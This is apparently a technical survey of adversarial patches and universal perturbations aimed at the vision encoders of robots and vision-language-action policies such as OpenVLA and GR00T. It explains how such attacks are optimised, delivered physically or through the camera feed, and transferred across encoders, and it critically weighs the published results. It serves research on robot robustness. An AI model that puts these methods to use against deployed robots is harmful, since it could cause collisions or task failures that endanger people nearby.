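# Adversarial Patches and Universal Perturbations Against Robot Vision

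## Robot vision encoders and the two kinds of attack

Adversarial patches and universal perturbations both alter the images a computer-vision system receives in order to make it err. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to a small area, such as a printed sheet on a wall or table, which an attacker optimises to mislead a model wherever it appears in view. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern, computed once, that misleads a model when added to almost any image. Researchers first studied both on programs that label photographs. The attacks are more serious for robots, because a robot moves according to what its vision software outputs, and because robots of quite different makes now contain closely related vision encoders. A vision encoder is the neural network that turns a camera image into numerical features that the robot's other software uses.

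### How a robot uses its encoder

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every square's vector using the vectors of all the others. The final vector for each square is called an image token. With squares 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels produces 16 rows of 16 tokens, or 256 in total.

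In a modular robot, the encoder feeds a program with one narrow job. A detector draws boxes around objects and classifies them; a depth estimator gives each pixel a distance; a segmenter assigns each pixel to a category such as floor, wall or person. A planner then computes a path from these outputs without using the image itself. *GroundingPI* (2026) describes a perception module of this sort that joins MoonViT-V2, the vision encoder of the Kimi K3 model, to a small language model. Given a written query, the module outputs the object's position in coordinates from 0 to 999, or "None" if the object is absent. An attack that changes correct coordinates to "None" hides the object from every later program, unless a second sensor such as a laser scanner detects it.

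A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such halfway product. It maps camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly to movements. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the computation as a chain:

y = f_act( f_llm( [ f_prj( f_v(x) ), tok(c) ] ) )

x is the camera image, c is the instruction and y is the movement command. The encoder f_v produces image tokens from x, and the projector f_prj converts them into the format the language model accepts. The language model f_llm processes them together with the words of the instruction, tok(c), and the action head f_act turns the result into y.

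*SACQ* (2026) uses the same four modules to describe two newer policies, which differ mainly in the action head. OpenVLA-OFT uses a small network that predicts a sequence of movements in one pass. GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's policy for humanoid robots, starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements over a fixed number of steps. With both policies, the robot carries out the sequence before it takes its next image, so a single distorted image can spoil several movements.

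An engineer defending a modular robot can log its bounding boxes and distances and compare them with other sensors, but with a VLA model, the engineer can compare only the movement. A count of missed boxes is therefore direct evidence of how an attack affects a modular robot, but only weak evidence of how it affects a VLA model.

### Which encoders robots use

OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions, pulling the features of matching pairs together and pushing the rest apart. Google trained SigLIP on the same kind of data but scored each pair separately, which works better with small training batches and for fine visual distinctions, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) found that early VLA models usually used CLIP and that developers have since come to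 prefer SigLIP and DINOv2.

OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy that attack studies often target, uses SigLIP and DINOv2 side by side because DINOv2 features help with spatial reasoning (*OpenVLA*, 2024). OpenVLA-OFT keeps both encoders and can use images from several cameras, such as one on the robot's wrist (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and SmolVLA, a much smaller policy from Hugging Face, both have SigLIP encoders. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) reports 256 image tokens for π0.5 and 64 for SmolVLA. GR00T N1.7 uses SigLIP 2, according to NVIDIA's model card *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, and NVIDIA says that its language backbone, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, takes in the image tokens together with the instruction.

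All five of these policies contain SigLIP or its direct successor, but their encoders are not all identical. SmolVLA uses the base-size SigLIP, while π0.5 uses one with different proportions. Developers who train an encoder further on robot data also change its parameters from the public version. Encoder choices are also still changing. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares SigLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and other encoders for robot control, including the one inside the language model Qwen3.5.

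### The two attacks as formulas

A patch replaces pixels. In the notation of Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, slightly simplified, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p is the patch and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch's area and 0 elsewhere; ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the attacker may choose any colours at all. The only limit is on area, which Lu and colleagues write into the problem as an explicit budget.

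A universal perturbation adds to every pixel and replaces none:

x′ = x + v, with |vᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

The bound ε keeps the pattern faint. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, set it at 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. They call v universal if adding it to x changes the classifier's label for at least a chosen share of natural images. An encoder alone outputs no label, so studies of encoders measure how far the features of x′ lie from those of x. On a robot, "universal" also means that v stays the same from one camera frame to the next. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, define perturbations more generally, allowing a separate one for each frame and view. An attacker would have to compute these while the robot moves.

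In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels replaces 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels, or 5%. Each of the 256 image tokens corresponds to a square of 14 by 14 pixels. Each side of the patch spans four or five squares, depending on its alignment with the grid, so the patch overlaps 16 to 25 squares, or 6 to 10% of them. It covers only four to nine completely. In OpenVLA, each image token joins the SigLIP and DINOv2 features of one square, so the patch overlaps the same squares in both encoders. A policy with 64 tokens in an 8 by 8 grid has squares twice as wide, and the same patch overlaps four to nine of them, up to 14%.

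These counts apply at the encoder's input. Later layers mix the tokens, so the disturbance can spread well beyond the squares under the patch. A universal perturbation affects all 256 tokens from the start, but it shifts each of the 150,528 colour values by at most 10, whereas the patch can set 7,500 values to anything.

### Computing one pattern for many images

An attacker can tailor a pattern to a single photograph, but a pattern that must work on images nobody has taken yet has to be computed over a large sample of images, in the hope that it will also mislead the model on new ones.

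Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the pattern v by going through the sample one image at a time. When v failed to change an image's label, their algorithm found the smallest extra change that would push that image over the classifier's decision boundary, added it to v, and trimmed v back to the permitted strength. It made several passes through the sample, until v changed the labels of enough of the images. They used 10,000 images, but a pattern computed from only 500 changed the labels that one network, GoogLeNet, gave to more than 30% of images outside the sample.

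Patches need a further step, because the attacker does not control how the camera will view them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy under the name expectation over transformation. The attacker lists the changes that a pattern may undergo between printer and camera (rotation, size, position, brighter or darker light, sensor noise) and optimises the average result over random draws from that list. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted the method to patches:

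p* = arg max over p of E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t to the patch p and pastes it on the image x at the location l. ŷ is the attacker's target label, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. In practice, a program samples a batch of each, pastes the patch, measures the model's score for ŷ, adjusts the patch's colours slightly to raise the score, and repeats.

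This method makes the attack much sturdier. Athalye and colleagues used it to alter 1,000 images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier output the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces. A classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100.

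A patch that must work across a wider range of views generally needs a stronger pattern. The method also covers only the distortions that the attacker included. A patch optimised for a fixed camera across the table may fail when a camera on a robot arm's wrist views it from a few centimetres away and at a steep angle.

The formula with ŷ describes a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong output. An untargeted attack only pushes the output away from the correct one, which is easier. For a VLA model, an untargeted patch typically drives the image tokens away from their values in the clean image, and the robot then fails at its task in a way the attacker did not choose. Xu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both pursued untargeted attacks, so their results provide little evidence about whether a patch could steer a robot into a movement the attacker chose.

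### What an attacker needs

In a white-box attack, the attacker has all of the victim model's internal parameters and computes the pattern on that model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to those parameters, and either queries the victim and observes its outputs or computes the pattern on a different model, called the surrogate. The surrogate method relies on transfer, meaning that a pattern computed on one model also works on another.

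Attacks on encoders that many policies share fall between white-box and black-box attacks. Xu and colleagues compared their attack with two earlier patches for OpenVLA, which required the parameters of both the encoder and the language model. Their own attack requires only the encoder's parameters. They call it model-agnostic, and it does not use information about the language model, the action head or the type of robot arm, but it is still not a black-box attack. Because the parameters of SigLIP and DINOv2 are public, the attack is easy to use against a policy whose developer left the encoder unchanged. Its success is much less certain if the developer retrained the encoder. Lu and colleagues assume less access, with full access to one surrogate policy and none to the policies they attack.

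The two attacks differ more sharply in how they are delivered. Anyone who can enter the room can put up a printed patch. To add a full-image perturbation to the camera feed, an attacker has to break into the robot's software or data link, and could then replace the whole image. Wang and colleagues classify one such attack on navigation, which adds a constant pattern to each input frame, as "physical", but by their own description nothing in the robot's surroundings delivers the pattern.

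An attacker can apply a universal perturbation physically by putting a pattern on the camera lens. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and fixed it over a camera. The optics blur each dot into a translucent blob that appears in every image, so the attacker can choose the dots' positions and colours but cannot reproduce the fine detail of a digital perturbation. They still obtained the wrong label they wanted 52% of the time on real video, averaged over five pairs of true and target classes. They computed each sticker to mislead on objects of a single class, so the attack is considerably narrower than one that works on "almost any image".

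### Origins

Both attacks were published in 2017. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented universal perturbations at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, after releasing a preprint in October 2016. On six image classifiers of the time, patterns with the bound of 10 changed the labels of 78 to 94% of images not used to compute them. Brown and colleagues introduced the printed universal patch in December. When they placed it as a sticker beside a banana, a classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Earlier printed attacks used spectacle frames made for one face or stickers made for one kind of road sign, but this patch required no knowledge of the scene. It was less effective on models not used to train it, and on a third-party phone app it had some effect only when it filled a significant part of the picture. All of these classifiers predate the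 transformer encoders in today's robots, so the percentages can't be used to predict how SigLIP behaves.

### Kinds of evidence

Studies of these attacks differ in how much of the robot they include. The most complete is a closed-loop test, in which the robot acts on what it sees and then sees the result. One full attempt at a task is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Any drop in that rate should be compared with a random-patch control, which repeats the test with an unoptimised patch of the same size, because a patch can also make a robot fail by hiding part of the scene.

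| Kind of study | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why one pattern could mislead many images or models, under stated assumptions | Whether a given encoder meets those assumptions |
| Image tests | How often a pattern changes features, labels or boxes | What a robot would do as a result |
| System studies | How a missed object passes through tracking and planning to a stop or a collision | How a policy without a separate planner behaves |
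| Simulated robot tasks | The change in success rate over many rollouts | The effect of real printing, light and cameras |
| Transfer tests | Whether a pattern works on models other than its surrogate | Whether it works on models outside the tested set |
| Physical trials | That an attack survives printing, light and motion | A dependable rate, when the trials are few |
| Tests of defences | How far a defence reduces the harm from known attacks | Safety against an attack recomputed to beat the defence, unless the testers tried one or proved a bound |

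## Theory: why one fixed pattern can mislead many images and models

A patch covers little of an image and a universal perturbation barely changes it, yet both mislead models on images not used to compute them. Part of the explanation is the encoder's attention step, which passes information between image tokens. Attention alone does not explain why one pattern works on many images, or on encoders the attacker did not have, so researchers have also looked for directions that many images share and for similarities between encoders.

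### How a few tokens come to dominate attention

In each layer of a vision transformer, the network computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_n exp(s_in), with s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_k

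Here q_i is the query of token i, k_j is the key of token j, and d_k is the dimension of both vectors. The layer mixes the value vectors in proportion to these weights and adds the mixture to token i's old vector. If one token has half the weight, it supplies half of the mixture, whatever the rest of the picture contains.

Because softmax is exponential, a modest lead in score is enough to take a large share of the weight. Among 256 tokens with equal scores, each has a weight of 0.4%. A single token that leads the other 255 by ln 255, or about 5.5, takes half the weight, and a lead of about 10.1 gives it 99%. But a patch of 50 by 50 pixels overlaps about 20 tokens, and if their scores rise together, each needs a lead of only ln(236/20), or about 2.5, for the group to take half the weight. A coarser grid offers no protection, because with 64 tokens the same patch overlaps about six, and each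 of these needs a lead of about 2.3 for the same result.

Real scores are never equal, but the differences change the required lead only modestly. If ten tokens on the important objects already score 4 above the background, a single hostile token must lead the background by 6.7 instead of 5.5, and each token in a group of 20 must lead it by 3.7 instead of 2.5.

This arithmetic covers one query, but to disturb the whole image, the tokens under the patch need high scores with most of the 256 queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, worked out when one key can score highly with that many queries. In an artificial setting, they let an attacker change each feature of a single token by at most ε, and looked for the smallest ε at which 95% of queries gave that token a weight of at least 0.99. The required ε shrank when they scaled up the matrices that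 produce queries and keys, lengthened the vectors, or moved the average of the token features further from zero. Large matrices and long vectors magnify a small change. An average far from zero puts all the queries in one region and all the keys in another, so a key that moves towards the queries becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Lovisotto and colleagues measured this value for the product of the query and key matrices in ViT-B, a standard image classifier. In the first layer, it rose from 0.80 before training to 61 after. In the sixth layer, it rose only from 1.2 to 4.8.

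Ordinary attacks make little use of the weakness. They follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the patch's colours raise the model's error fastest. Where softmax has pushed the attention weights close to 0 or 1, a small change in score barely changes them. In the models tested, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth as large as the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore designed their attack to raise the scores directly, before softmax.

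The patch measured 16 by 16 pixels and sat in the corner of the image, covering exactly one token's square and 0.5% of the picture. An ordinary gradient attack cut ViT-B's accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 85.0% to 13.5%, and an improved optimiser cut it to 3.1%. Adding the objective on the attention scores lowered it to 0.1%. Patch-Fool, a concurrent attack that raises the weights after softmax, left accuracy at 17.5%, as expected if saturation is the obstacle.

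The results were less consistent on DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B but was trained differently. DeiT-B had higher singular values than ViT-B but resisted the attack better. The improved optimiser reduced its accuracy to 16.8%, and adding the objective that targets all queries made the attack slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 19.3%. Large singular values make the attack possible, but they do not predict which of two models is easier to attack.

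The result closest to a robot's problem concerns DETR, a detector that passes convolutional features through a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near the top left corner and targeted one of at least 625 tokens. That token needs a lead of about 6.4 to take half the weight, according to the formula above. In one of the larger versions, mean average precision, a standard detection score out of 100, fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under an ordinary attack and to 2.1 with the attention objective. In a smaller version, it fell from 53.0 to 21.0. The score excluded boxes that lay mostly on the patch, so the objects DETR missed were elsewhere in the image.

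These were white-box attacks that used a new patch for each image, always in the same position. They show how a small area can disturb a whole picture, but not whether one patch can do so in many pictures. This is plausible because the gap between the query region and the key region comes largely from the network's learned parameters, so a key that reaches the queries in one image should land near them in others. However, this is an inference from the mechanism, and the experiments did not test it.

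Later evidence from robot policies suggests that attention matters less. Lu and colleagues optimized their patch for several objectives at once, one of which rewards attention from the words of the instruction to the image tokens under the patch. When they dropped this objective, the attacked model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 62.5% of simulated tasks instead of 61.5%, a difference well within chance for 400 rollouts. When they dropped the objective that displaces the image features, the success rate rose to 85.75%, against 97% with no patch, so about two-thirds of the patch's effect disappeared. However, the attention objective applies to the language model, which comes after the encoder. Captured attention inside the encoder may itself displace the features, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

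### Directions that many images share

A universal perturbation can work without a small group of tokens outweighing the rest. The oldest explanation for it is geometric and comes from work on convolutional classifiers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space with 150,528 axes, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier divides this space into a region for each label, and the border of a region is its decision boundary. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets the boundary at a right angle.

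In a space with D axes, only about 1/√D of a random vector's length lies along any chosen line, so random noise has to be about √D times as long as the shortest route to the decision boundary to cross it. For an image of this size, √D is 388. If the shortest routes for different images pointed in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation could work no better than random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated in 2016 that random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to mislead a classifier on most ImageNet photographs, whereas their universal pattern had a length of 2,000.

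They concluded that the routes must have directions in common, and tested this on the network CaffeNet. They found the 100 directions that best summarised the shortest routes for many images, then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space these directions span. This vector changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the full space and 85% for the optimised pattern. Since the first two vectors were both random, the increase from 10% to 38% comes from the shared directions alone.

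The gap between 38% and 85% remained. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, derived what to expect under two models of the boundary. In the simpler model, it is flat near each image. Suppose the shortest routes lie almost entirely in a subspace with m dimensions, and take the length of the shortest route as the unit. There is then a vector v with

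length of v ≤ √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ))

such that adding v or subtracting it changes the label of all but a share δ of images. The number e is about 2.718, and ξ measures how far the routes stick out of the subspace.

With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the bound is 82 units, well below the roughly 388 that random noise needs. For deep networks, however, the subspace typically has more dimensions than there are classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and with m = 1,000 the bound is 261 units, which hardly explains why faint patterns work. The result also allows the vector to be either added to an image or subtracted from it. When the boundary is flat, a step that brings one image closer to it may take another further away, so for two equally common classes, one fixed vector can mislead a linear classifier on only half of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues themselves concluded that the flat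 model does not fully explain the vulnerability of deep networks.

Their second model allows the boundary to curve. If it bends around the image like the side of a bowl, a step along the curved direction crosses it whichever way the step goes, which removes the difficulty with signs. Let κ be the curvature, in the same units, in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace that many images share. The bound becomes

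length of v ≤ √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ

and it now applies to v itself. With m = 100, δ = 0.2 and a curvature of 0.1, it comes to 5.3 units. Stronger curvature lowers it further.

Measurements agree with the curved model, at least in small networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested LeNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. They used 100 images to find the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the subspace of these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, though they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to mislead the network on most images. The group's original algorithm did about as well with at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of shortest routes to the boundary did clearly worse. The boundary was almost flat along random directions, so strongly curved directions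 are rare, but different images share them.

The geometric account also explains why many different patterns can fool the same network. A subspace contains many different vectors, and the 2016 algorithm found quite different patterns for the same network when it went through the images in a different order. For the same reason, training a network to resist a few patterns should leave it vulnerable to others. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the network VGG-F on images altered with ten patterns, a newly computed pattern still changed 76% of labels, down from 94%. A second round of retraining brought no further improvement.

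Different networks share some of these directions. The curved subspaces of LeNet and a second network overlapped far more than two random subspaces would, and most directions found on CaffeNet were also curved for VGG-16. This fits the earlier finding that a pattern computed on VGG-19 changed between 53% and 74% of labels on five other networks, compared with 78% on VGG-19 itself.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a robot's encoder. SigLIP and DINOv2 have no labels, and so no decision boundary until someone adds a program that makes decisions from their features. The nearest equivalent is a set of directions in which a small change to almost any image moves the features a long way. The theorems do not establish that a transformer encoder has such directions, so researchers have to check by measurement. If the directions do exist, removing them may reduce accuracy. *A Survey On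 Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports that Jetley and colleagues found in 2018 that a classifier's vulnerability and predictive power were intertwined, which suggests that any gain in robustness lowers accuracy.

### The pattern as a feature of its own

In the geometric account, a universal perturbation is a shift that happens to work on many images. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that the pattern contains a strong feature that the network can detect without the photograph, and that the photograph underneath acts as noise.

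To test this, they fed the classifier VGG19 a photograph, a pattern, and the sum of the two, and recorded the scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They calculated how closely the scores for the sum correlated with those for the photograph and those for the pattern. To check the method, they did the same with 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. When the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's in 96% of cases.

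A model's scores for a photograph with moderate random noise added still correlated at 0.91 with its scores for the photograph alone. Adding a universal pattern aimed at the label "sea lion" instead reduced that correlation almost to zero, and the scores for the combined image correlated more strongly with those for the pattern alone. By contrast, the scores for a perturbation tailored to one image correlated only weakly with those for the combined image, so such perturbations seem to work only in combination with their own image.

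If photographs act only as noise to the pattern, an attacker should be able to compute it from any photographs. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns on unrelated images and found them about as effective as patterns computed on the classifier's own training data. This would mean an attacker needs no footage of the place where a robot works. The evidence is weaker for untargeted patterns, which also had more influence than the photograph, but by a smaller margin. The patch attacks on VLA models by Xu and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues are untargeted.

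Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what these features consist of, using ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ten broad classes of photographs. They cut small windows out of a targeted universal pattern and tested each one alone. The most effective windows were those in which a person could make out the target class, such as a bird or a cat's head. The patterns also kept part of their effect when shifted sideways or upwards, while a perturbation tailored to one image dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. These results fit the account of Zhang and colleagues, which predicts features that work in many positions and on many backgrounds.

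Networks often rely on faint statistical cues that go with a class in the training data and that a small perturbation can reverse. Perturbations tailored to one image exploit these cues heavily. To test whether universal perturbations do too, Park and colleagues next altered training images with perturbations aimed at randomly chosen classes and labelled each image with its target class, so that the perturbation was the only link between image and label. A new network trained on image-specific perturbations classified 74.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. One trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell gradually as each pattern was computed for more images, from 57.4% for groups of 8 to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256.

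As a pattern becomes more universal across images, it thus seems to lose much of the signal that other networks can use. In line with this, Park and colleagues found that universal patterns transferred less well than image-specific ones, both to a second ResNet-18 and to VGG16. They counted only cases in which the other network gave the intended label, which is a stricter test than counting label changes, as was done in 2016.

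The geometric and feature accounts are hard to separate. With a universal perturbation added, GoogLeNet put most photographs under a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues supposed that these labels occupy large regions of the image space, but the result also looks like a strong feature overriding the picture. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jetley and colleagues combined the two ideas by proposing that universal perturbations behave like features by using the highly curved directions. Either account explains fairly well why one pattern works on many images. The case is weaker for why it works on many models, because the geometric evidence comes from a handful of convolutional networks and the experiments on features suggest that transfer should be limited.

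### What similarity between encoders guarantees

Lu and colleagues approached transfer without labels or boundaries. Let z(x) be the surrogate's features for an image x and g(x) the victim's, both taken after the encoder and the projector. They assume that a single matrix A approximately converts one into the other:

g(x) = z(x)·A + e(x)

The residual e(x) is whatever the matrix fails to capture. Now compare an image with its patched version. Write Δz, Δg and Δe for the changes in the three quantities, and assume that Δe never exceeds a length ε. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the equation for the patched one gives

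Δg = Δz·A + Δe

The residual can cancel at most ε of the converted shift, and multiplication by A cannot shrink any vector by more than A's smallest singular value, σ_min. Therefore

‖Δg‖ ≥ ‖Δz·A‖ − ‖Δe‖ ≥ σ_min·‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose the patch shifts the surrogate's features by 10 and the residual changes by at most 2. If σ_min is 0.5, the victim's features must shift by at least 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If σ_min is 0.05, the formula gives −1.5, which guarantees nothing because a shift can't be smaller than zero. The formula guarantees a shift only when σ_min is above 0.2. In the easiest case, the victim uses the surrogate's encoder and projector unchanged, so A leaves every vector as it is, the residual is zero, and the victim's features shift by the full 10.

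The derivation is sound, but it applies to real encoders only if they meet its assumption. Lu and colleagues compared the features of a surrogate and a target policy in two ways. A linear regression from the surrogate's features to the target's gave an R² of about 0.654, meaning that a single matrix accounted for about 65% of the variation in the target's features. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for pairs of directions, one in each feature space, along which the features rise and fall together. The best pairs had correlations close to 1. They concluded that the two models share a low-dimensional subspace, with a remainder that one linear map does not capture.

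A shared low-dimensional subspace is good evidence that some shifts carry over from the surrogate to the victim, but it does little to support this bound, because σ_min describes the worst direction in the whole space. If the victim's features match the surrogate's perfectly along 50 directions out of several thousand but don't vary with the others, σ_min is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The same is true whenever the victim's features have fewer dimensions than the surrogate's, as a much smaller policy's often do, because the matrix must then map some directions to zero.

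The R² also does not determine the size of ε. It reflects the average error over a collection of images, weighted towards the directions in which features vary most. The bound, however, requires a limit on how much the residual changes for every pair of clean and patched images. An optimised patch produces features that ordinary photographs rarely produce, so the linear fit may be least accurate on patched images.

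The same proof does support a narrower claim. Let P·Δz be the part of the surrogate's shift that lies in the k directions A preserves best, and let σ_k be the smallest singular value among those directions. Then

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_k·‖P·Δz‖ − ε

With σ_k = 0.5 and ε = 2, a shift with a component of 8 in the shared directions guarantees a shift of 2 in the victim, while a component of only 3 guarantees nothing, even if the shift's total length is 10. On this reading, an attacker gains little from a larger shift unless it points along the shared directions.

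Lu and colleagues' comparisons fit the narrower claim better than the original one. Their bound leads them to recommend enlarging the sum of the absolute changes in the surrogate's features. When they removed this objective from the patch, the victim's success rate rose only from 61.5% to 64.0%. Removing a second objective, which turns the features away from their clean direction regardless of the size of the shift, raised the success rate to 70.75%. The patch also did much less harm to π0, a policy with a different backbone, as expected if it shares fewer directions with the surrogate. However, these results are for whole policies, while the bound covers only features. Even a large shift in the victim's features leaves the robot's movement unchanged if the later modules do not respond to it.

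An attacker who cannot measure the shared directions can still search for them by using many surrogates at once. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single universal perturbation on collections of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-style encoders. They optimised it to make the features of the altered image as different as possible from those of the clean one, on average over the encoders in use. Each step uses a small selection of encoders, giving preference to those that the pattern has misled least so far. A direction that affects only one encoder contributes little to this average, so the search tends to find directions that many encoders share.

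The perturbation also worked on encoders outside the collection, and larger collections made it more effective. The shared-subspace idea predicts this result, and the encoders tested are much closer to those in robots than LeNet or VGG. However, the surrogate encoders were all trained on images paired with text, unlike DINOv2. A pattern made from directions that CLIP-style encoders share might therefore distort the SigLIP features that OpenVLA's projector receives but not the DINOv2 features.

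## Image tests on vision encoders: how far a universal perturbation carries

Huang and colleagues tested their universal perturbation attack, X-Transfer, on nine encoders that they had not used to compute the perturbation. One is a SigLIP model. OpenVLA, π0.5 and SmolVLA use encoders from the same family, so X-Transfer is probably the most relevant universal perturbation for robot encoders. However, they tested it only on still images.

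A perturbation can transfer to new images from the dataset used to compute it, to other datasets, to other encoders and to other tasks. It may transfer well to one of these and badly to another.

### Choosing among many surrogates

Running every surrogate at every step of the optimisation would be slow, so X-Transfer runs only some of them each time: 4 from a pool of 16, 8 from 32, or 16 from 64. To choose them, the program gives each encoder i a score:

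score_i = R_i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

R_i is a running average of how similar encoder i's features for altered images are to its features for the clean ones, so it is high for encoders that the pattern does not yet mislead. n_i is the number of times the program has used encoder i, and n is the total across the pool, so the second term is large for encoders it has rarely used. For example, when n is 400, an encoder with a similarity of 0.3 and 40 uses scores 0.3 + 0.55 = 0.85, while one with a similarity of 0.2 and 10 uses scores 0.2 + 1.09 = 1.29. The program picks the second encoder, even though the pattern already misleads it more.

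At each step, the program adds the current pattern to 1,024 ImageNet photographs and runs the highest-scoring encoders on them. It then changes each colour value in the pattern by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 255, in the direction that lowers the average similarity. Finally, it clips the result to a bound of 12, or 4.7% of the range. The pattern is complete after one pass through ImageNet.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that their attack succeeds mainly because it draws on a large pool of surrogate encoders, although they give more credit to the similarity measure, which steers the program towards resistant encoders. With a single surrogate, the pattern reduced the victims' classification accuracy by 48.4% on average. With a pool of 16 and a random choice at each step, the reduction was 66.9%, and adding the similarity measure raised it only to 69.2%. The scheme's main benefit is that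 it makes a large pool practical, since running one encoder per step worked about as well as running all 16 and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8.

### Nine victims from the CLIP family

The attacked encoders were five from OpenAI (two convolutional networks and three vision transformers), a base-size SigLIP, and large transformers from the CLIP variants EVA-CLIP, CLIPA and MetaCLIP. All can classify a photograph without further training. A program compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "an image of a stop sign" and picks the nearest phrase. In a retrieval test, the program looks for the caption for a given image, or the image for a given caption.

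Huang and colleagues measured damage as a relative drop. If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the drop is 50%. They compared X-Transfer with three earlier attacks on CLIP:

| Attack | Surrogates | Drop in classification | Drop in finding the caption | Drop in finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCLIP | 1 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| ETU | 1 | 49.8% | 40.2% | 32.8% |
| C-PGC | 1 | 51.6% | 43.8% | 35.7% |
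| X-Transfer | 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% |
| X-Transfer | 16 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% |
| X-Transfer | 32 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% |
| X-Transfer | 64 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% |

For the earlier attacks, the table gives the variant with the largest average drop in classification. The comparison somewhat disadvantages two of them. *AdvCLIP* (2023) presents a universal patch for an attacker who has the original encoder and wants to mislead programs built on it. Its 3.1% therefore shows that the attack does not transfer to other encoders, but is little evidence of how it performs in its intended setting. C-PGC, introduced in *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024), trains a network to turn fixed noise into a pattern and alters the text as well as the image, but Huang and colleagues altered only the images.

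*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (2024) introduced ETU, which aims to transfer across models, datasets and tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined ETU's objective with their pool of 16 encoders, the drop was 48.2%, slightly less than with a single encoder. More surrogate encoders seem to help only when the objective suits all of them. X-Transfer's objective only compares features, so it makes sense for an encoder of any architecture.

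X-Transfer did more damage than the earlier attacks on each of the nine victims, but the average across them does not give the figure for SigLIP. The pools of 32 and 64 also contain a larger SigLIP model, trained on the same data as the victim, and close relatives of several other victims. This set-up is realistic, because a real attacker could also use the public SigLIP models, but it provides no evidence about unfamiliar kinds of encoder.

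### New datasets and chosen outputs

Huang and colleagues computed the pattern on ImageNet and applied it unchanged to seven other classification datasets. With the pool of 64, the drop was 63.4% on ImageNet itself, 57.1% on STL-10 (everyday objects), 65.0% on SUN397 (scene photographs), 89.4% on German traffic signs and 97.8% on CIFAR-100. Changing the dataset therefore did not consistently weaken the pattern. The very large drops are partly due to tiny photographs that are easy to disturb. On CIFAR-10, even a pattern computed for ordinary image classifiers caused a drop of 79.3%.

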